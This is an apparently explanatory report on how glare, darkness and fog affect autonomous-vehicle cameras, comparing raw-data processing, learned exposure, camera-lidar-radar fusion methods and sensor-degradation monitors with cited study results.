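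Unprocessed raw data came last in every row, even though they contain everything the picture does, partly because the differences between their values can be very small. If the brightest value that a 24-bit sensor can record is set to 1, shaded tarmac might have a value of 0.0001 and a pedestrian in dark clothes 0.00005. A detector first trained on ordinary photographs, whose values are spread between 0 and 1, barely responds to such a small difference. Raising both values to the power 1/2.2, a common brightness curve, makes the difference about 80 times larger. The curve adds no information, but it makes the existing information easier for the network to use.

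Wang and colleagues found the same effect in their tests on the fourth set of images, which contains 7,785 raw photographs. The Cascade R-CNN detector scored 16.8 percent with unprocessed raw data, compared with 18.1 percent in an earlier study that applied a brightness curve and 18.4 percent with the standard picture. These scores are lower than those in the table because they use a stricter measure of overlap. Wang and colleagues' method, which treats the green pixels separately from the red and blue ones and mixes the results according to local brightness, scored 23.3 percent. It also scored higher than the standard picture in low light, rain and fog, but ran slightly slower, at 38 frames per second instead of 41.

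With a second detector, raw data scored 20.5 percent even without the special method, compared with 16.6 percent for the standard picture. But Wang and colleagues took the 16.6 percent figure from the earlier study rather than training that version themselves, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

Learned processing does not always improve detection. *Dark-ISP* (2025) presents a small network for processing raw low-light images and reports better results than existing methods on three image collections. But when Liu and colleagues tested it on the darkened photographs, the detector reached 71.4 percent, compared with 83.9 percent with the standard picture. Speed is less of an obstacle. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes a network with only about 3,000 parameters that processes a 4K image in under 27 milliseconds.

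These results support Musk's claim better for darkness than for glare. In the first row of the table, learned processing of raw data beat the standard picture by 5.2 percentage points, but on overexposed photographs the gain was only 0.5 points. The simulated overexposure was also mild. Liu and colleagues' detector did as well on those photographs as on the normally exposed originals, which would be unlikely with the sun in the frame. Both studies measured accuracy rather than calibration, so they don't show whether a detector that uses raw data is less likely to make confident errors.

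Raw data also complicate the fleet argument. They vary much more between sensor models than finished pictures do, because the standard processor evens out such differences. Liu and colleagues found that a detector trained on raw data became much less accurate when the exposure, the colour of the light or the number of bits differed from the training data. A company with several generations of cameras on the road can't simply pool their raw recordings. Training on mixed sensors with learned processing reduces the problem, and raised accuracy from 60.6 to 68.7 percent on a mixture of two datasets.

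### Learned exposure control

Raw data help only if the exposure was suitable. An ordinary controller aims for an average brightness, which may suit the sky better than the pedestrian. In 2021, Emmanuel Onzon and colleagues instead trained an exposure network together with an object detector, so that the network learned to choose exposures that minimized the detector's errors.

Yan and colleagues extended this approach to control both exposure time and gain. Their network takes the current frame and its settings and predicts the settings for the next frame. Because their simulator could not provide the network with information on how a small change in exposure would affect motion blur, they rendered four versions of each frame with slightly different settings and regularly adjusted the network towards the settings that gave the best detection.

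They tested the method in a driving simulator. With realistic noise, a standard camera with learned exposure reached an accuracy of 31.8 percent, and a camera with an optimised sensor and lens but an ordinary brightness controller reached 30.3 percent. When they made the noise ten times stronger, the standard camera fell to 26.3 percent and the optimised one, whose pixels had about 14 times the area, fell to 28.8 percent. Learned control therefore could not make up for small pixels in poor conditions, although the cameras also differed in position and focal length, which may explain part of the difference. Optimising the camera and the controller together gave the best result at both noise levels, with 32.5 and 29.6 percent.

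*AdaptiveAE* (2025) applies a related idea to pictures merged from several exposures. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to balance blur against noise.

All these controllers choose one exposure for the whole image, so when a scene's brightness range is too wide, they lose detail in part of it. *Neural Block-wise Auto-exposure* describes a method for sensors that can expose each block of 16 × 16 pixels for a different time. A network looks at a preliminary image and sets the time for each block. Training compares the chosen and ideal exposure times by their ratio rather than their difference, because an extra millisecond hardly matters to a block that needs 20 ms but gives a block that needs 0.1 ms 11 times the light it needs, causing it to clip. The method worked better with a raw preliminary image, which distinguishes more levels in the highlights.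 The researchers trained it on 350 still scenes, so the experiment does not show how well it would work if a car moved between the preliminary image and the final one.

### Pixels with a larger capacity

A pixel that holds more charge can take a longer exposure before it clips, and the overflow capacitors described earlier have raised that capacity. Each pixel of the two-stage sensor presented in December 2025 holds about 860 times as much charge as the 10,000-electron pixel in the earlier example, which would add about 59 dB of range at the same noise.

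Another approach is the modulo sensor, in which a pixel that reaches its maximum starts again from zero instead of saturating. With 256 levels, true values of 250, 260 and 270 come out as 250, 4 and 14, and software infers from the sudden drop that the count has started again. Contreras, Monroy and Bacca (2025), in *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, found that a standard detector performed about as well on such images as on high-dynamic-range ones, and much better than on saturated ones. The inference is harder at a sharp edge, where the brightness may jump by more than a pixel's full range between neighbouring pixels.

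Larger pixel capacity can also help with scattered light. In the low-sun scene described earlier, veiling glare raised the brightness of a pedestrian in dark clothes to 280 candelas per square metre and that of the shaded tarmac to 360. Suppose the sky near the sun has a brightness of 100,000. To avoid clipping the sky, a pixel that holds 10,000 electrons needs an exposure so short that it collects only 28 electrons from the pedestrian and 36 from the tarmac. The difference of 8 is no larger than the typical noise in it. A pixel that holds a million electrons can expose 100 times longer and collect 2,800 and 3,600, a difference of 800, which is ten times the noise of 80.

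### Where the information is gone

The claim that the raw data still hold the information fails when the pixel itself is full. If the wall and the van both have a raw value of 4,095, the raw data don't distinguish them either. Some pixels level off gradually, so brighter surfaces still differ slightly near the top of the range. In Liu and colleagues' simulated sensors, which include this effect, a surface at four times the nominal limit gives 4,092 and one at eight times gives 4,095, so almost all of the twofold difference is lost.

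Software can fill in a clipped area with detail learned from other images, but *Neural Block-wise Auto-exposure* notes that this invented detail is often implausible. Even convincing detail would be dangerous in a car, because a network that fills a washed-out patch with clear road could turn missing data into a confident error.

Scattered light sets a second limit. Glare reaches the pixel as photons, as light from the scene does, so raw data contain both. Close to the image of the sun, the veiling glare might be 100 times stronger than in the example. The million-electron pixel would then collect about 200,000 electrons from each of the pedestrian and the tarmac. The difference would still be 800 electrons, but the noise in it would be about 630, so a single pair of readings could barely show the pedestrian. Ghost images from lens reflections are harder to remove, because software would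 need their shape before it could subtract them.

Fog scatters light before it reaches the camera. If visibility is 50 metres, an object at that distance has a contrast of 5 percent, which is the usual limit for human sight. A pixel with 10,000 electrons has noise of 1 percent, and contrast falls to that level at about 77 metres. Musk's estimate that cameras see slightly better than people in fog is therefore plausible in principle, although scattering in the lens would reduce the advantage. At 100 metres, the contrast is 0.25 percent, and the camera would have to average many pixels or frames to detect anything.

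Raw data from dark scenes preserve faint differences that noise removal may delete, but they still contain photon noise. According to Playtech's *Elon Musk explică de ce Tesla Robotaxi nu circulă toată noaptea*, Musk still maintained in October 2026 that analysing photon counts lets the system extract more information from very dark images. But Tesla's Austin taxis still stopped running at 11 p.m.

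### What NHTSA knows about Tesla's system

NHTSA has been investigating crashes in which FSD was on and glare, fog or dust reduced visibility. In March 2026, almost a year after the investor call, the agency wrote that it did not know when Tesla had introduced direct photon counting or which vehicles had it. It is therefore unclear whether Musk's statement applied to the cars that crashed.

In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks Tesla to describe the feature in technical detail, say how far it reduces the effect of glare, list the hardware and software versions that have it, and provide all test results. For each crash, Tesla has to state whether the car had the feature and whether it would have improved detection. NHTSA also asks for the greatest distance at which the system detects objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. These figures would test the camera-only position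 more directly than the academic experiments, which used other cameras and networks.

NHTSA (2026) also asks whether Tesla's public statements, including a post by Musk that FSD "can operate in all conditions", match what the system can do. Most answers were due on 12 August, but the agency gave Tesla until 23 September to answer the question about changes made to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility.

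## The case for combining several kinds of sensor

When glare blinds a camera, a lidar or radar covering the same area may still measure objects the camera misses. Contrary Research, an investment research site, lists Waymo, Zoox and the Chinese companies Baidu and Pony.ai among the robotaxi operators that combine several kinds of sensor, partly to cope with a failed or blocked sensor. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, also combines them. How much this helps in glare depends on how the software treats a sensor that has just become unreliable.

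### Why Waymo adds lidar and radar

When Waymo (2020) introduced its fifth-generation hardware, it said that lidar can identify objects when the car is driving into the sun and on moonless nights. Strong sunlight shortens a lidar's range, but in the earlier calculation the lidar could still detect objects up to about 98 metres away.

Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars with overlapping views (Waymo, 2024). In February 2026, Waymo announced that cars with this hardware would begin driving without a human (Waymo, 2026). It said that their 17-megapixel cameras can pick out details in deep shadow while high beams shine into them, and that a redesigned lidar avoids distorted points near highly reflective signs. Waymo is therefore improving its cameras and lidar as well as combining sensors, although the announcement gives no test results for glare or signs. The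 cars also clean and heat their sensors automatically (Waymo, *Creating an all-weather Driver*, 2025), which should reduce flare because dirt on a lens scatters light.

In August 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepted part of Tesla's argument, saying that cameras are a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching human drivers. But he said that for a car that must be much safer than a human driver, weak sensing makes the safety curve flatten out "way too early", according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. He also rejected the cost argument. According to Electrek, he thinks today's lidar prices are a poor basis for a long-term decision because each hardware generation has drastically cut the price.

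Dolgov said that the sensors complement one another and are "not backups to each other". Waymo referred to "safe backup functions" in its 2024 announcement, and in its February 2026 announcement it described lidar and radar as "necessary redundancy" when a camera's view is limited. Both descriptions are partly right in glare, because lidar can back up a blinded camera by detecting a stationary lorry but cannot read the traffic light beside it.

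Tsui (2026), in the conference talk *ML at Waymo*, reports that Waymo's cars drove more than 170 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025. They had 82 to 92 percent fewer crashes than average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, depending on whether the count covers airbag deployments, injuries or serious injuries. Because these figures cover the whole service, we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from lidar and radar. A comparison with Tesla would not settle that either, since companies lack the common safety metrics needed to compare their systems statistically, according to Waymo's software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai (Fortune, 2025).

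### Mobileye's two separate systems

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes a car with two subsystems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each builds its own complete model of the surroundings and can drive the car alone. Mobileye tests them in separate groups of development vehicles. In the finished car, the camera subsystem is the main one and the other is a safety backup.

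This separation is meant to make testing easier. Mobileye argues that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it. If each subsystem misses such an object once in 10,000 hours and the misses are unrelated, both miss one in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Engineers can check a rate of one in 10,000 hours with tens of thousands of hours of recordings. Mobileye says a system that merges the sensors before building its model would need hundreds of millions of hours after every software update.

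The calculation assumes that the subsystems fail independently, but fog can weaken cameras and lidar at the same time. It also assumes that the car reacts whenever either subsystem reports an object. False alarms add up under that rule, so two subsystems that each report a phantom obstacle once in 100 hours would cause about one false alarm every 50 hours.

Another reason to keep the subsystems separate, according to Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, is that the car can continue with one if the other fails. He says a car that merges its sensors early would have to stop driving at once in the same situation.

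### Three levels of fusion

Software can combine sensors at the level of raw data, learned features or final decisions.

At the raw-data level, the software might project each lidar point into the camera image, so that a pixel has a distance as well as a colour, and feed the result to a single network. This gives the network all the detail but requires precise alignment in space and time. If a car turns at 10 degrees per second and the lidar measures 50 milliseconds after the camera, a pedestrian 50 metres away appears about 44 centimetres out of place.

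At the feature level, a separate network turns each sensor's data into features, the internal numbers that represent edges, shapes and parts of objects. Many systems then place the features on a common grid that represents the road from above, called a bird's-eye view, and another network detects objects from that grid. According to Waymo (2025), its Sensor Fusion Encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs both objects and features for later stages. ServeTheHome (2026) reports that Waymo built a chip for this step.

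Speed is one reason for having a dedicated encoder. Waymo also uses a vision-language model for unusual situations, but says such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness (Waymo, 2026). In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dolgov gives the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car, when milliseconds matter.

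In decision-level fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges the finished lists of objects. Mobileye's two models of the surroundings are close to this design. A blinded camera can't corrupt the lidar's detections, but the merged list may omit objects that each sensor detects only weakly. If the camera and lidar detectors each give a pedestrian a score of 0.45 and the cut-off is 0.5, both lists omit the pedestrian, although the two weak detections together might have justified braking.

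### How a blinded camera can cancel a radar detection

The occupancy grid described earlier shows why adding up the sensors' evidence can go wrong. The software converts p, the probability that an area of road is occupied, into log-odds, which it can add:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds are zero at a probability of 50 percent, positive above it and negative below it. Suppose the software starts with an even prior, so that before any measurement it considers the area equally likely to be occupied or free. A stationary car is in the area, but glare has washed out the camera image, and the camera software estimates only a 2 percent chance that the area is occupied. The radar software estimates 90 percent.

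| | Probability | Log-odds, plain sum | Log-odds, camera weighted at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 2% | −3.89 | −0.39 |
| Radar | 90% | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Sum | | −1.69 | 1.81 |
| Combined probability | | 16% | 86% |

In the unweighted sum, the camera's confident error outweighs the radar's correct detection, and the car may drive on. The last column multiplies the camera's log-odds by a reliability weight of 0.1, which is equivalent to changing the camera's estimate from 2 percent to about 40 percent. This raises the combined estimate to 86 percent. Any weight below about 0.56 would raise it above 50 percent.

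Repeated measurements widen the gap between the plain and weighted results. If the software adds the same pair of estimates for three successive frames, the plain result falls to 0.6 percent and the weighted one rises to 99.6 percent. Adding them this way overstates the evidence, as it does with repeated lidar scans, because the same glare affects every frame.

The result also depends on the prior. If the software expected only 5 percent of areas to be occupied, the camera's 2 percent would be slightly lower than expected, and the plain combination would give about 78 percent. Engineers who choose the prior therefore help decide which sensor prevails.

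### When sensors disagree

Musk asked which sensor wins when they disagree. In the example, the result depends on how strong each estimate is and how much the software trusts it, so neither sensor wins automatically.

The same numbers can arise on an empty road. Suppose the camera has a clear view and correctly gives 2 percent, while the radar misclassifies the echo from a steel bridge as a car and gives 90 percent. The plain sum of 16 percent is then the better answer, and a camera weight of 0.1 would make the car brake unnecessarily, so no fixed weight is right in both cases.

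This part of Musk's objection holds. A second sensor helps only if the weights suit the conditions at that moment, and a car with badly chosen weights could be less safe than one with cameras alone. But leaving out the radar does not solve the problem. A camera-only car would use 2 percent in both cases, which is right under the bridge and wrong in the glare, and it would have no conflicting measurement to suggest an error.

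Waymo also said in its February 2026 announcement that it offers driverless service on an expanding network of freeways, where Musk had said its cars could not drive. Uber chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi, whom Musk was answering, says all of Uber's self-driving partners combine the three kinds of sensor, according to Asianet Newsable. But he thinks cameras alone could reach superhuman safety "at some point in the future".

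### Networks that depend on one sensor

Networks that fuse learned features learn implicitly how much to rely on each sensor, and they often come to depend on whichever is most useful in ordinary conditions. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) found that the fusion networks of the time detected no objects when the lidar data were missing, even though the cameras still worked.

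Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, repeated this kind of test with a network called BEVFusion, on drives from a public collection called nuScenes. They also tested an improved version of their own. The table shows mean average precision in percent:

| Test data | Cameras only (DETR3D) | Lidar only (CenterPoint) | BEVFusion | Improved version |
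|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 34.3 | 56.3 | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| Strongest simulated sun glare | 18.7 | 54.3 | 56.3 | 59.4 |
| Darkest simulated night | 2.0 | 56.3 | 62.1 | 63.6 |
| No camera images | 0.0 | 56.3 | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| No lidar data | 34.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.8 |

The rows for glare and darkness support Waymo's position. The camera-only detector lost almost half its accuracy in glare and nearly all of it in the dark, while BEVFusion remained usable. Still, the strongest glare reduced BEVFusion's accuracy as much as losing the cameras altogether. Without lidar, BEVFusion detected nothing, although a camera-only detector would still have scored 34.3. The simulated night darkened the images but left the lidar data unchanged, and the simulated sunlight added only a few false lidar points.

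Results from real night recordings are similar. In *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared detectors on the night scenes in nuScenes. Camera-only detectors scored 12.0 to 21.2 percent, lidar-only detectors 35.4 to 37.5 percent, and detectors that combined the two 36.6 to 45.1 percent. The best combined detectors clearly beat lidar alone, but the weakest scored within the lidar-only range.

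*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested networks that combine cameras with radar and found that they depended strongly on the camera. Deliberate changes to the images disrupted object detection and distance estimates, while attacks on the radar data generally did less harm. The paper recommends comparing the sensors' data with each other and, if that leaves doubt, with what the system predicted from earlier frames. Manipulated images differ from glare, but a car with only cameras and radar would be vulnerable to glare if its network relied as heavily on the images.

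### Measuring the information in an image

One way to set the weights is to measure how much information each part of the sensor data contains. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, an early example, used entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. They calculated it for patches of 16 × 16 pixels:

entropy = −sum over all values of (share of pixels with that value × log₂ of that share)

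The entropy of a 256-pixel patch is zero if every pixel has the value 255, 1 bit if half are 255 and half are 200, and 4 bits if the pixels are spread evenly over 16 values. A trained layer turns the entropy into a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies each sensor's features at that location. A completely clipped patch can therefore receive a low weight while the rest of the image keeps a high one.

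The researchers drove 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe with a camera, lidar, radar and a gated camera, which sends out infrared flashes and records only light returning from chosen distances. They trained their networks on clear-weather data and tested them in real fog, rain and snow. These are their scores for detecting cars, as average precision in percent at moderate difficulty:

| Detector | Clear weather | Dense fog |
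|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| Lidar only | 57.3 | 25.2 |
| All sensors, joined at the start | 76.6 | 69.2 |
| All sensors, joined just before the final boxes | 78.0 | 68.5 |
| Features exchanged throughout, no entropy | 80.3 | 77.3 |
| Features exchanged throughout, with entropy | 85.6 | 81.5 |

In fog, both simple ways of combining the sensors did worse than the camera alone, because the networks had learned to rely on lidar, and the fog had ruined the lidar data. With the entropy weights, the combined sensors again did better than the camera. Some scores rose in fog because those scenes contained fewer hidden cars.

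The vehicle and the weather were real, but the sensor that failed was the lidar, not a camera in glare. Entropy should be a good way to detect large clipped areas, but it may be misleading in other cases. A cloudless sky or the side of a clean white lorry also has low entropy, and noise and patterned lens flare can raise the entropy of a useless patch.

### Learned gates

A network can learn the weights itself through a gate, a small part of the network that multiplies features by a number between 0 and 1, usually a different number for each place in the image. Engineers often train the gate together with the detector, so the gate learns only from whether the final boxes are right, without labels showing which pixels are damaged.

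Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, found that such a gate can make detection worse. They added a camera to an existing network for lidar and radar and tested it on K-Radar, a collection of drives in fog, rain, snow and good weather. With the camera added but no gate, one version scored 78.6 percent for detecting cars. A gate trained only on detection errors reduced this to 76.4 percent.

Their own method gave the gate direct examples. They labelled each image as clean, partly blocked or completely blocked by snow, rain or fog. Using the clean and completely blocked images, the network learned when the camera's features agreed with those from lidar and radar at the same spot. It could then rate individual points in partly blocked images, and these ratings served as training examples for the gate. Once trained, the gate needs only the camera image to estimate a reliability between 0 and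 1, and the network multiplies the camera's features by

0.2 + 0.8 × reliability

so even the worst pixels keep a fifth of their strength. With this method and a tolerance for small misalignments between the sensors, the score rose from 78.6 to 82.0.

With a second lidar-radar network, the benefit was clearest when weather blocked the camera:

| Camera image | Lidar and radar only | Camera simply added | Camera with reliability gate |
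|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.8 | 69.8 | 72.2 |
| Partly blocked | 73.0 | 68.8 | 74.5 |
| Completely blocked | 38.8 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

Adding a completely blocked camera to the lidar and radar reduced the score by more than a third. The gate recovered almost all of this loss but could not do better than lidar and radar alone, because the image contained no useful information.

These results come from real drives, so they are closer to real traffic than most research on corrupted sensors. Applying them to glare would require new labelled examples, because a low sun looks different from snow on a lens. The test counted only cars. The gate rates only the camera, so it can't reduce the influence of a lidar dazzled by a road sign. The two gated networks were also slow, processing about 4 and 7 frames per second on a desktop graphics card, although most of the slowdown came from adding the camera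 rather than from the gate.

### Training with missing sensors

Engineers can also teach a network not to depend on one sensor by removing sensors at random during training. Zhang and colleagues removed lidar data from a quarter of the examples and camera data from another quarter. On its own, this worked badly. BEVFusion's accuracy without lidar rose from 0 to only 12.1 percent, while its accuracy fell from 56.2 to 44.1 percent without cameras and from 66.9 to 56.1 percent on normal data.

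The improved version adds a separate route for the camera data. One part of the network, called an expert, uses lidar distances to place camera features on the bird's-eye view, and a second expert estimates the distances from the images alone. A small network called a router mixes the experts' results, and a gate then adjusts the camera and lidar features together.

The order of training mattered. The researchers started with a working camera-only detector, then trained the router and gate with sensors missing, and finally adjusted the whole network. Without lidar, the finished network scored 32.8 percent, about the same as the camera-only detector it started from (32.6). When they skipped the first stage, it scored 2.1. The additions increased processing time by only 0.05 milliseconds, to about 41 milliseconds per frame.

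This partly answers Shashua's claim that a car with early fusion has to stop when a sensor fails, because a fused network can keep a working fallback. But this fallback was less than half as accurate as the full system. The design also suits lidar failure better than camera glare, because the router receives only lidar features and cannot directly detect a blinded camera. That task falls to the gate. In the strongest simulated glare, the improvement was about 3 percentage points.

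### Choosing between expert networks

Park, Kim and colleagues separated the sensors further, in a network with one expert for camera features, one for lidar features and one for both together. For each possible object, a router uses the nearby features to choose which expert produces the final box.

A simpler method is to run all three experts and keep the box with the highest confidence score. When the researchers tried this, accuracy on normal data fell from 70.3 to 33.4 percent, because the experts' scores were not comparable and a wrong box from one could score higher than a correct box from another. With the router, accuracy was 71.2 percent. An engineer who settles disagreements by trusting the most confident sensor may therefore choose the wrong one, as with the glare-blinded camera in the occupancy example.

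The router also learned from examples with a whole sensor missing. Without cameras, it sent every object to the lidar expert, and without lidar it sent 92 percent to the camera expert. Under simulated sunlight, however, it made the same choices as on normal data, sending 94 percent of objects to the joint expert, 6 percent to the camera expert and none to the lidar expert. Accuracy in sunlight was 65.2 percent, compared with 63.6 percent for an earlier fused network.

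The joint expert may have been the right choice if the simulated glare left most of each image usable. But the figures contain no evidence that the router recognised glare, and training with complete sensor loss may not prepare it for a camera that still produces plausible but misleading images. Researchers could test this more thoroughly with a toolkit from Possenti and colleagues, which adds 94 kinds of fault to camera, lidar and radar data at four levels of severity. It also labels the fault in each frame, which helps researchers develop monitors that identify the faulty sensor.

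### Glare in robot navigation

*Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (Tsai, 2026) tested reliability weights against glare, using an indoor robot. The robot's depth camera projects an infrared pattern and calculates distances from how the pattern appears. Polished floors, glass and sunlight disrupt the pattern, which leaves holes in the depth image and produces false obstacles.

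A small network rates the reliability of every pixel from 0 to 1. To create training examples, Tsai compared views from several robot positions, because a real obstacle stays in place as the robot moves while a reflection shifts. The robot's map starts with an even prior of 0.5 in each cell and ignores any pixel with a reliability below 0.3. For the others, the update is

new value = 0.85 × old value + 0.15 × reliability × obstacle evidence

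Under severe glare, the researcher compared this combination of weighting and a cut-off with simpler versions:

| Method | False obstacle rate | Free space shown as free | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reliability estimate | 43.2% | 51.5% | 28.6% |
| Weighting only | 18.5% | 72.4% | 65.2% |
| Cut-off only | 4.8% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| Both | 5.6% | 89.7% | 91.4% |

Weighting alone let some false obstacles build up over time, and the cut-off alone also removed useful measurements at the edges of real objects. Combining the two reduced emergency stops from 6.8 to 0.9 per 10 metres. In rooms where sunlight from a window saturated the infrared image, the share of completed trials rose from 15.5 to 85.5 percent. The reliability network took 6.5 milliseconds per frame on a small onboard computer, which is fast enough for use in a car.

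The numbers do not transfer to cars. The robot moved through three kinds of indoor space, all of which also appeared in the training data, and its map used only depth measurements of up to 5 metres. The robot also had only one depth camera, so the study tested how to weight one sensor's pixels, not how to resolve a conflict between sensors.

The main danger also differed, because glare made the robot see obstacles that were not there, whereas a car in glare may miss a real one. A method that suppresses doubtful obstacles could make that worse. In Tsai's formula, if a detected obstacle counts as 1, repeated detections bring the map value to the reliability score, so the value of a cell whose obstacle is detected with a reliability of 0.6 would never reach the 0.7 at which the robot marks the cell as occupied.

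Tsai acknowledges that the robot may miss real obstacles when most of its view is unreliable, for example near large mirrors, and suggests that it should then slow down and measure again from other positions. A car could also fill in the missing area with data from radar or lidar, if those sensors are still working.

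## The case for detecting a blinded sensor and limiting the vehicle

Lowering a sensor's reliability weight, slowing down and switching to another sensor all require software that detects when a sensor has stopped giving useful data. Many safety engineers and regulators therefore argue that every set of sensors needs degradation detection, which checks whether each sensor is still reliable and triggers a warning or a change of behaviour if it isn't. On this view, engineers should expect every sensor to fail at times and limit what the vehicle does until the sensor recovers.

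The argument applies to cars with and without lidar. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) makes it for autonomous systems in general, because perception errors feed directly into decisions about where to drive. In one of the paper's examples, sunlight saturates a camera and hides other cars. Williams proposes a model that uses conditions such as fog, ambient light and camera settings to predict how likely the detector is to find a car. The model would also cover objects that the detector misses. The paper does not test the framework.

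### Broken sensors and overwhelmed sensors

The international standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a worn-out photodetector or crashed firmware. A saturated camera is not malfunctioning, so the hazards it causes fall under a separate standard, ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. Possenti and colleagues explain that these hazards arise when an outside condition exposes a limit of the system's performance. In glare, the low sun exposes the limit of the camera's dynamic range.

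A self-test of the electronics might check the supply voltage and confirm that every pixel responds. A camera pointing at the sun would pass this test, so software has to assess the image data to detect the glare.

Some failures fall under both standards. A crack in a lens is a hardware fault, but it can let in moisture, which then scatters light. In November 2026, Possenti and colleagues published a taxonomy that sorts sensor faults by cause and includes such combinations. The 94 routines in their fault toolkit cover these categories:

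| Cause | Example | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cracked lens, weakened laser | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Environment | Glare, fog, dirt on the sensor | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Alignment and settings | Sensor knocked out of position | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Sensor software | Frozen or delayed data | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Combination | Cracked lens with condensation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 41 | 27 | 26 |

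The routines insert faults in bursts of consecutive frames, and some faults grow from mild to extreme, so researchers can measure how long a monitor takes to detect them. But the severity levels are not based on measurements of damaged sensors. The camera routines also alter finished images, so they can't reproduce what glare does to raw pixel values. Possenti and colleagues caution against reading the results as safety figures.

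They also match each check to the faults it suits: comparing sensors with each other for misalignment, checking timestamps for software faults, and monitoring each sensor's own data for hardware and environmental faults, including glare.

### Checking the camera image

The simplest check for glare counts the pixels at the top of the camera's brightness range. A similar count at the bottom detects darkness.

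Counting clipped pixels over the whole picture can miss a small but dangerous patch of glare. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high that covers 60 degrees from side to side, a pedestrian 50 metres away fills about 1,100 pixels, or 0.05 percent of the picture. If the alarm requires 1 percent of the pixels to clip, a patch of glare 18 times the pedestrian's size does not trigger it. With a much lower threshold, streetlamps and white vans would trigger it all the time. Counting separately in each part of the picture, and giving priority to the road ahead, reduces the problem, but the software still cannot distinguish a clipped white van from a clipped patch of road.

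Veiling glare and fog can hide objects without clipping any pixels. Software can detect both conditions by measuring contrast, for example the typical difference between neighbouring pixels. Contrast has the same weakness as the entropy measure described earlier, because an empty road under fresh snow has little contrast and patterned lens flare adds some.

### Checking lidar data

Software can predict where many lidar beams should land. If a lidar sits 1.8 metres above a flat road, a beam angled 2 degrees down should hit the road about 52 metres ahead. If most downward beams return nothing, or return points only a few metres away, something is probably blocking them. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) describes how dense fog produces a ring of points close around the lidar.

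Puddles deflect laser beams, according to the same paper. A wet road can therefore return too few points even when the lidar would easily detect a car on it. Hills and traffic also change where the beams land, so the software has to allow for both.

Another check looks for scattered points. Neighbouring beams usually hit the same surface and measure similar distances, while noise varies at random. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) divides the lidar's view into a grid and calculates the spatial autocorrelation of the distances in each cell:

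I = (N / W) × sum of w × (r₁ − r̄)(r₂ − r̄) over all pairs / sum of (r − r̄)² over all points

Here N is the number of points, r̄ is their average distance, and r₁ and r₂ are the distances of the two points in a pair. The weight w can be larger for points that lie close together in the lidar's view, and W is the sum of the weights. If four beams in a row measure 20, 20, 40 and 40 metres, and only adjacent beams count as pairs, I is 0.33. If they measure 20, 40, 20 and 40 metres, I is −1, the value for extreme scatter. Both sets have the same average and overall spread, so those two measures alone could not distinguish them.

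Heavy rain can also produce dense clusters of weak points, so the method considers unusually low intensity. It ignores unusually high intensity because a nearby road sign usually causes it. This avoids many false alarms but makes the check unsuitable for lidar saturation. Blooming around a sign produces bright points that lie close together at the same distance, which the formula rates as a solid surface. A ghost pedestrian behind glass would probably pass the check as well.

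A damaged sensor can appear healthier than a clean one. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025), a Virginia Tech study for NHTSA, tested cameras, lidars and radars with coated panels in front of them. In some cases the readings became less uncertain, probably because the coating removed weak signals and left only the strongest. A monitor that checked only for noise would have missed the damage in those cases.

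### Monitors that learn what damage looks like

A neural network can learn to recognise several kinds of damage at once. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained one on street images with 12 kinds of artificial damage, including glare, wrong exposure, darkness and a blocked lens. For each kind, the network estimates a severity s between 0 and 1. A formula then combines the estimates into a single health score:

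health = product over all kinds of damage of (1 − s)^w

The exponent w is larger for more dangerous damage. It is 1.65 for glare, 1.84 for a blocked lens and 0.76 for image compression. Because the formula multiplies the terms for each kind of damage, one serious problem is enough to lower the score. With a glare severity of 0.3 and no other damage, the health score is 0.56, which counts as critical. A plain average over the 12 kinds of damage would give 0.975.

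Aher increased each kind of damage step by step and compared the monitor with an object detector. The monitor raised an alarm when its health score fell below 0.8, and the detector counted as failing when it had lost a fifth of its accuracy. The detector failed under seven kinds of damage, and the alarm always came first, on average 0.47 earlier on the severity scale. Neither the detector's own confidence nor three standard measures of image quality gave early warning.

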